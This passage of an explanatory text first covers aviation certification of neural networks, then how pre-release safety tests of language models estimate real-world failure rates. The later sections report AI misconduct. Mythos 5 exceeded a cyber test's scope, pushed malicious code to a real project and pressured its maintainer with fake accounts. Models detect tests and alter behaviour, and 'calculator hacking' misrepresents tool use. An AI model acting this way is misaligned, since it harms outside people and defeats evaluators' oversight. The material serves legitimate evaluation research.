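EASA developed much of this approach in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a network that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in camera images. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second system. The network processes one image at a time and draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft. Conventional software then joins the boxes from successive images into a track.

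The severity of a failure depends on whether a pilot is also watching for traffic. If the system stops working without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, Cima and colleagues rate the failure as hazardous when the system only advises a pilot, and as catastrophic when the aircraft flies itself. For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer that relied on testing alone would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A statistical guarantee for the network can therefore be only one part of the safety argument, alongside the tracking software, other sensors and the pilot.

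The main product of the first project was a development process shaped like a W. Aviation engineers traditionally work along a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests that match each level of the design. EASA calls the W-shaped version a key enabler for certifying machine learning. It contains a second V because a learned system needs testing once as a trained model and again as software on board:

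1. Set the requirements for the system and its learned component.
2. Collect, label and split the data.
3. Choose the type of model, the metrics and the training method.
4. Train the model.
5. Test the trained model on held-out data and estimate how well it generalizes.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. Test the converted model, since the conversion may have changed its behavior.
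8. Check independently that the data met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.
9. Verify the whole system against its requirements.

### What the generalization bound assumes

The fifth step is where learning theory comes in. Cima and colleagues write the guarantee they want in the form

E[ m(f(x), f̂(x)) ] < E_in + ε,

where x is a random input from operation, f̂(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and m measures the size of the mistake. E_in is the average error during development, and ε is an allowance that shrinks as the dataset grows. For a held-out test set and zero-one loss, Hoeffding's inequality supplies the allowance. Bringing it down to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million independent images.

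The guarantee depends on a requirement that Cima and colleagues call double-sided. The training, validation and test data must be independent draws from the distribution of inputs in operation, and so must the inputs the network receives in flight. As with the exam rule, the manufacturer has to argue in advance that the distributions match, in this case based on routes, seasons and cameras.

Images captured in flight are not independent, because successive video frames show almost the same scene. An error rate averaged over all operation can still be correct, but it doesn't show how the errors cluster. Suppose the network misses another aircraft in 1% of images, and the tracking software needs at least one detection in ten images. The bound on the average error is the same whether or not the misses are independent, but the chance of missing the aircraft in all ten images is very different.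 If the misses are independent, that chance is 10⁻²⁰. If they all come from the 1% of encounters in which the other aircraft blends into the ground, it is 1%.

Cima and colleagues discuss isolated mistakes, which may disappear when a single pixel changes, and mistakes caused by difficult conditions or too little training data, which tend to persist. They therefore want average errors for separate parts of the operating conditions as well as for the whole. They also favor keeping the network's task small by having it process only single images and leaving anything that depends on time to conventional software, which engineers know how to analyze.

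### Permitted ranges are not a distribution

A manufacturer describes the intended inputs in an operational design domain (ODD). EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, gives the current definition, which requires a set of operating parameters, each with its "range and distribution." The permitted range of one parameter may depend on another. The learned component's domain can be narrower than the aircraft's.

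Engineers often write down only the ranges of operating conditions. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, list altitude, lighting, weather and a geofence as possible parameters for a system that uses a camera to land, and give an example restriction of operating only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Even as a range, this is imprecise because the sun's height at a given time changes with the season. At 52 degrees north, the noon sun is about 61 degrees above the horizon in late June but only about 15 degrees in late December.

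Suppose a landing network has the following domain:

- height above the runway: 60 to 300 meters
- visibility: 5 to 20 kilometers
- sun angle: 5 to 65 degrees above the horizon

The table divides visibility at 10 kilometers, sun angle at 15 degrees and height at 150 meters. The error rates are invented, and the images in each row are split evenly between the two height bands.

| Visibility | Sun | Error below 150 m | Error above 150 m | Share of test images | Share in winter |
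|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | High | 0.1% | 0.2% | 80% | 20% |
| Clear | Low | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Hazy | High | 0.5% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Hazy | Low | 4% | 10% | 1% | 30% |

The network's error rate is 0.33% on the test images and 2.5% in winter, although every winter image is within the permitted ranges. The network is the same, and so is its accuracy in every row. The ranges alone guarantee only that the error rate is no higher than that of the worst combination, which is 10% here, and only if conditions within each combination stay the same. In the hospitals' specification, a list of ranges would fill in the population clause but not the clause on permitted distributions.

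The domain definition also has to specify how often combinations of parameter values occur, because a separate distribution for each parameter is not enough. In the test images, 10% are hazy and 11% have a low sun, but only 1% have both. If the haze at another airport were morning fog that occurred only when the sun was low, 10% of images would have both, even with the same individual shares. The error rate would rise to 0.84%, and checking one parameter at a time would not detect the change.

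Most developers have little help defining an operational design domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) presented their work in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as the first rigorous description of such domains for aviation. EASA tells developers to define a domain but gives no further guidance on how, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

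### Completeness and representativeness

EASA tries to address the difference between ranges and distributions with requirements on the data. *Completeness* means that the data cover the whole domain with no important gaps. *Representativeness* means that conditions appear in the data about as often as they will in operation. The test images in the example are complete because they include every combination, but they aren't representative of how often those combinations occur in winter.

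The concept paper turns these ideas into numbered objectives, which EASA (2024) summarized in a presentation. DA-03 requires the applicant to define the parameters of the domain, and DM-08 requires confirmation that both the domain and the datasets are appropriate. LM-04 requires quantifiable generalization guarantees, and LM-14 requires the applicant to check them on the test data. The LM-14 check cannot reveal a mismatch between the data and operation, for example if the applicant collected all its images, including the test images, in summer. DM-08 is the safeguard against such a mismatch, and it depends on the applicant's knowledge of the domain.

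It is also hard to meet both requirements with the same test images. Of the 10,000 images in the example, only 50 were taken above 150 meters in haze with a low sun. With so few images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 19 percentage points for the error rate. With 1,250 images for each of the eight combinations, the margin would be 3.8 points, but the unweighted average would no longer estimate the error rate for any real season. The manufacturer can recover a meaningful average by weighting each combination by how often it occurs in operation, but a list of ranges doesn't include those frequencies.

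### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis tried existing methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions.

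Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP Final Report* that generalization bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. A bound that counts the possible networks, like the one Bagnall and Stewart proved in Coq, would require about 44 billion examples for a margin of 5 points on a network with ten million 32-bit weights. More refined bounds measure the size of the weights instead, but some of these measures rise when generalization improves. A held-out test set avoids the problem because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a network of any size.

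Galibert and colleagues add that every such bound rests on assumptions about the data, and they found almost no dedicated tools for measuring completeness or representativeness. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. Some methods gave useful information about tabular and image data, but those they tried on speech did not. The difficulty is partly one of principle, because measuring either property objectively requires knowing the true extent and distribution of the conditions, which is itself in question.

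They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and close analysis of the remaining errors. A 95% accuracy target, for example, does not specify which 5% of cases the system may get wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, later checks may catch them, but if they all occur on lightning strikes, the system is useless for one of its two purposes.

The network in the collision-avoidance application has to reproduce a finite table of advisories, so developers can compare the two on every entry. They therefore don't need to assume anything about how often each input in the table occurs. This is a special case, because no such table exists for camera images or speech.

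### Counting the covered combinations

For applications with a few numerical parameters, developers can at least measure completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (April 2026). It divides each parameter's range into bins, lists every combination of bins, removes irrelevant ones, and counts how many of the rest contain at least one test case.

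They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
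| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from fixing the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advisory. Two further rules remove about 60% of the remaining combinations, leaving 76,416. The first drops encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other in the time left. At a closing speed of 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, an aircraft ten seconds away is kept only if it is within about 630 feet vertically. The second drops encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

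The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Without the two rules, coverage was 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.36%. Stefani and colleagues had expected low figures, because nobody had designed those simulations to cover the domain. The list of missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn it into new simulations. The figures also show that a large dataset can have low coverage.

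Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative, but the second rule is questionable because it assumes that the aircraft will continue as it is. An aircraft descending away from another can level off and climb back toward it. The first rule allows for such a change by assuming the fastest possible approach. The reduced list also covers only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. A claim of completeness therefore depends on the argument for each removal.

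Full coverage would still be weak evidence about errors. One correct answer in a combination is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 95% for that combination. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct answers on random cases from that combination, or about 23 million for all 76,416. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also deliberately leave the likelihood of each combination out of their measure, so it addresses completeness but not representativeness.

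The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10 billion. Stefani and colleagues suggest merging related parameters and using coarser bins where less is at stake, but they have not yet tried the method on a domain of that size.

### Checking the inputs in flight

An aircraft may leave the domain, however carefully the manufacturer defines it. Under EASA's objective EXP-05, the system should therefore be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the specified boundaries, again in both range and distribution. Statistical error monitors, like those for the hospitals, cannot do this during a flight because they need labels and nobody is there to supply them.

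A color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, far too many for a direct test of the distribution. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few quantities, such as brightness, contrast and the camera's altitude. If these have the wrong distribution, so do the images. But the images can have the wrong distribution even if these quantities have the right one, just as two distributions can differ even if the fooling distance between them is small. Correcting an image can also hide a problem. Software that brightens a dark picture makes its brightness normal but doesn't restore the detail lost in the dark.

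A neural network can also learn a compact description of normal images and flag those that it reconstructs badly. This detector may notice more, but engineers will find it harder to explain what it checks. For any detector, Cima and colleagues want an estimate of how often unfamiliar data will get past it. If 1% of images are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of them, then 0.1% of all images reach the network it protects undetected, and the guarantee does not cover them. But the 90% depends on which unfamiliar images occur, and a manufacturer can test the detector only on those it has thought of.

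Some engineers would rather rely on a monitor than on the network. In a design described by the standards body ASTM, a simple, well-tested monitor checks a complex component and switches to a backup when something goes wrong. Cima and colleagues accept this design where it is possible, such as when a taxiing aircraft can stop if GPS shows that it has left the centerline. But a monitor that detects when the network has missed another aircraft would itself have to find aircraft in images, so it would be about as complex as the network. The backup can also be dangerous, for example if the aircraft stops on a runway in use. Even a perfect monitor detects failures without making them rarer. Cima and colleagues therefore want high assurance for the network, the tracking software and the input monitor together.

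*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests of an input monitor at DLR. A drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing pad, and mannequins stood in for the people. The network's operational design domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 meters, speeds up to 10 meters per second, camera tilts up to 10 degrees and a fenced area of an airfield. In October 2022 the team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside these limits, and recorded 6,993 images. They labeled a random sample of 587.

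| | All labeled images | Only images within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were right) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separate easier conditions from harder ones. But the network missed 13% of the mannequins even within them, so staying in the domain does not by itself make the landing safe. The 587 images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from twelve flights along the same route over one airfield. They can't show how the network would perform over grass or in rain.

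Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape on one flight to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, were similar to those on other flights. Only the amount of sharp edges clearly differed, at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A monitor without that measure would probably have accepted the images.

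The monitor also compares image properties with their distribution in the training data and rejects images that are too unusual. It can do no more than this when it checks one image at a time. In the landing example, a hazy image with a low sun is unusual but permitted, and the danger is that too many such images arrive. Detecting that requires testing the whole sequence, for example with a conformal test martingale, and someone has to decide what the aircraft should do if the test raises an alarm after 200 approaches. Torens and colleagues have not connected their monitor to the autopilot. It warns a human pilot, who sees the same images and can abort the landing.

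### Where the rules stand

EASA's concept paper describes itself as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA may still refer to it when setting the conditions for approving a particular product.

EASA is still developing the formal rules. According to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms of the rulemaking task, EASA plans to build a general framework from the concept paper and then adapt the regulations for each area of aviation, from aircraft design to air traffic control. EASA published its first proposal, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The public had three months to comment. Avionics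 and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to individual areas.

Industry is writing a standard of its own, which would give manufacturers an agreed process to follow. EUROCAE in Europe, which calls it ED-324, and SAE International in the United States, which calls it ARP6983, have worked on it together since 2019. In its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE says supporting information is due in mid-2027, along with an analysis of what the standard leaves out for systems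 that learn by trial and error.

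## Safety tests of language models as samples of real use

Chatbots run on language models, which produce text in response to a prompt. Users can type anything, so developers can't list the intended conditions of use as an aircraft manufacturer can for its network. Before releasing a new model, developers test it on a set of prompts and look for harmful or dishonest answers. If they find none, they would like to conclude that such failures will be rare in use. That conclusion assumes the test prompts are a sample of real use, and it needs much the same kind of specification as the hospitals' error rate.

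### No failures in 3,000 prompts

Suppose a model answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent draws, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That probability falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ ln 20 / 3000 ≈ 0.1%,

so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. (Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 2.2%.) A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To limit the expected number to one, the developers would need about 300 million prompts without a failure.

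The calculation relies on four assumptions. The last column of the table shows the upper limit on the failure rate when one of them fails in a particular way and the others hold.

| Assumption | Specification | Basis | Example of a violation | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative prompts | Each prompt is a random draw from the conversations the claim covers | Construction for past conversations, argument for future ones | 1% of real use is of a kind absent from the test | 1.1% |
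| Independence | 3,000 separate draws | Construction | 100 templates with 30 variants each, which pass or fail together | 3% |
| Correct grading | The grader flags every failure | Data on known failures | The grader misses half of all failures | 0.2% |
| Same behavior | The model answers a test prompt as it would answer the same request from a user | Data can refute it | The model recognizes 99% of the prompts as tests and never fails on those | 9.5% |

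In the first row, the model could fail in every conversation of the missing kind, so the limit is 99% × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. This allows up to about 1.1 million failures in 100 million conversations. More prompts of the same kinds cannot bring the limit below 1%. In the last row, only 30 of the 3,000 prompts provide evidence about real use. If the model recognized all 3,000, the test would give no limit.

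### Prompts from real conversations

Many safety tests are not meant to represent real use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one group of its tests as a search for the most concerning actions a model might take, regardless of how likely the situations are in practice. A failure in such a test shows that the model can fail, but the share of failed prompts does not estimate the failure rate in real use.

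OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has tried sampling real use directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details, and keep the conversation up to that point.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.
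4. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the existing tests 7 times. Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

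However, for GPT-5.4, predicting that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well as replaying and took much less work. Replaying was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was clearer among the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody knows before the release which ones they will be.

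The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and prompts were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup, such as the software that ran the model or its tools. The setup caused most of the largest errors, and its imperfect imitation of ChatGPT caused more error than the covariate shift between one model's users and the next's. Without the setup problem, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

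Randomly drawn prompts represent only the conversations that were eligible for sampling. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If these made up 20% of all use, the worst-case upper bound on the overall failure rate would be above 20%, however many conversations OpenAI replayed. A lower bound than this requires an argument that the model behaves similarly in the excluded conversations.

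Coding agents are harder to replay because they run programs and change files, and an unreleased model should not do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of these actions, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real transcript from pairs of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% once the simulating model had access to the original transcript, the code and records of past results. OpenAI has since made such forecasts a regular part of its safety reports, including the one on GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for the earlier model Sol.

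Outside researchers have no access to these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They replayed about 100,000 of the chats, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.003%. Their forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For six categories of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Short chats from 2023 contain few such requests.

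### Errors by the grader

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release in these studies. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The comparison therefore tests whether the prompts and setup were realistic, but not whether the grader was right.

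Checking a grader for missed failures takes a lot of work if people have to read the answers it passed. If they read 3,000 of these and find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.1% are failures, and they have done as much work as grading the original test by hand. Giving the grader answers that are known to be failures takes less work. If it flags all 59 in a random sample, it misses at most 5% of failures of that kind, again with 95% confidence. But people have already noticed the known failures, so these may be easier to spot than the others.

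Some failures are visible only in the model's *chain of thought*, the working text it writes before its answer. Developers can usually read all of this text, but outsiders cannot. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error of their forecasts for misaligned behavior rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for forecasts of answers that conceal the model's uncertainty.

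### When a model recognizes a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if its input differs. If test inputs, including any tool results, had exactly the same distribution as real ones, the fourth assumption would follow from the first. In practice, the fourth assumption depends on how well the model can distinguish test inputs from real ones. This is a kind of fooling distance, with the model itself as the distinguishing test.

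Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the original chains of thought for remarks about being tested for *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model acts as intended.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Chain of thought mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
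| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for covert misbehavior | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| A public coding test, SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% |

If the model's behavior depended on the source only through this classification, its failure rate could differ between real and replayed conversations by at most 0.26 percentage points. That is small compared with the rate of a common failure. But it equals 260 cases per 100,000, far more than the calculator hacking rate of 35.2 per 100,000, so this similarity alone is not enough to forecast a rare failure.

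The coding test also shows that a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it. Recognition does not always change what the model does, but studies have found an effect in some cases. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cites work on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

In July 2026, researchers got an unusual chance to study this question when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code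 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it targeted "personas," as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that information indicating that the maintainer was real had no effect on how often the model attacked. They resumed the task from just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of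 25 runs.

A model's claim to be in a simulation is weak evidence about why it acts as it does. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favored the conclusion that the environment was a simulation, which would make the attack acceptable. Such reasoning can also mislead graders. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a similar incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior because the model's reasoning justified it.

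They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often four of the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |

A model that recognizes a test can behave better or worse in it than it would in real use. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often but suspected such a test much more often. Either better alignment or better recognition of tests would explain the drop in attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the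 consequences were real.

Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which would limit its rate of attempts to 1% if the runs were independent. But the runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each, and if a scenario always has the same outcome, the limit is 3%. Both limits apply only to scenarios of the kind the researchers generated, and only if the model's suspicions didn't change its behavior.

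One response is to make tests harder for models to recognize. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish the test transcripts from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. In a later round, however, AISI could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed the models' behavior, and it noted that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

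### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a perfectly realistic test can be too small to reveal rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million, but would occur about ten times in 100 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from each prompt.

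A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The *elicitation probability* p of a prompt is the probability that the answer shows the behavior being tested for. Researchers can measure p even when it is far too small for the behavior to appear in the test, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. p varies greatly between prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

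Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b,

with constants a and b. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of largest values, motivates this formula. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and the formula describes the tail of one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

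The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in magnitude, and the forecast is that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase.

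| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The developers would probably see no failures if they tried each of their 1,000 prompts once. Yet they could forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

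Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value behind a forecast of 1.7% could be anywhere from 0.17% to 17%.

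The test data can contradict the straight line only within the range of the test. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of a special kind that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. But 90,000 prompts have an 83% chance of containing at least one. This is the same contamination argument as in the compensation payments example. The extreme-value assumption rules out such cases.

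The method also requires test prompts and real prompts to have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and they point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to its answers.

### Repeated attempts by one user

An average failure rate describes a conversation picked at random. A determined user aims every attempt at the same failure, can adapt each one to the previous answer, and continues until one succeeds or the user gives up. These attempts are not independent draws from ordinary use, so a test that samples ordinary use does not cover them.

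Repeated attempts can make a low rate misleading, even if the user learns nothing from earlier answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1%, this is 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. If the probabilities pᵢ differ between attempts, the chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

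This would hardly show in the average failure rate. Suppose 100 of these users make 1,000 attempts each during a period with 100 million conversations. About 63 of them succeed at least once, but all their attempts produce only about 100 failures, which raises the average failure rate by 0.0001 percentage points.

The average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are spread over prompts. Suppose one model fails with probability 0.01% on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.01% and a 74% chance of passing a test of 3,000 random prompts. But anyone who knows one of the second model's bad prompts can produce the failure every time. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar concentration in the AISI incident. When Anthropic restarted Mythos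 5 from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of the replays, although only 9 of the 43 original runs had involved any unsanctioned actions.

When a single success could do serious harm, the specification should limit the probability that a user ever succeeds, rather than the probability of success in each conversation. Capping the number of attempts helps enforce this limit. If a user gets at most 20 attempts, and each has at most a 0.1% chance of success given everything that came before, the user succeeds with probability at most 2%, even if the attempts depend on each other. But the 0.1% has to hold for the most effective prompt the user could find, and a test on 3,000 random prompts bounds only the average success rate.
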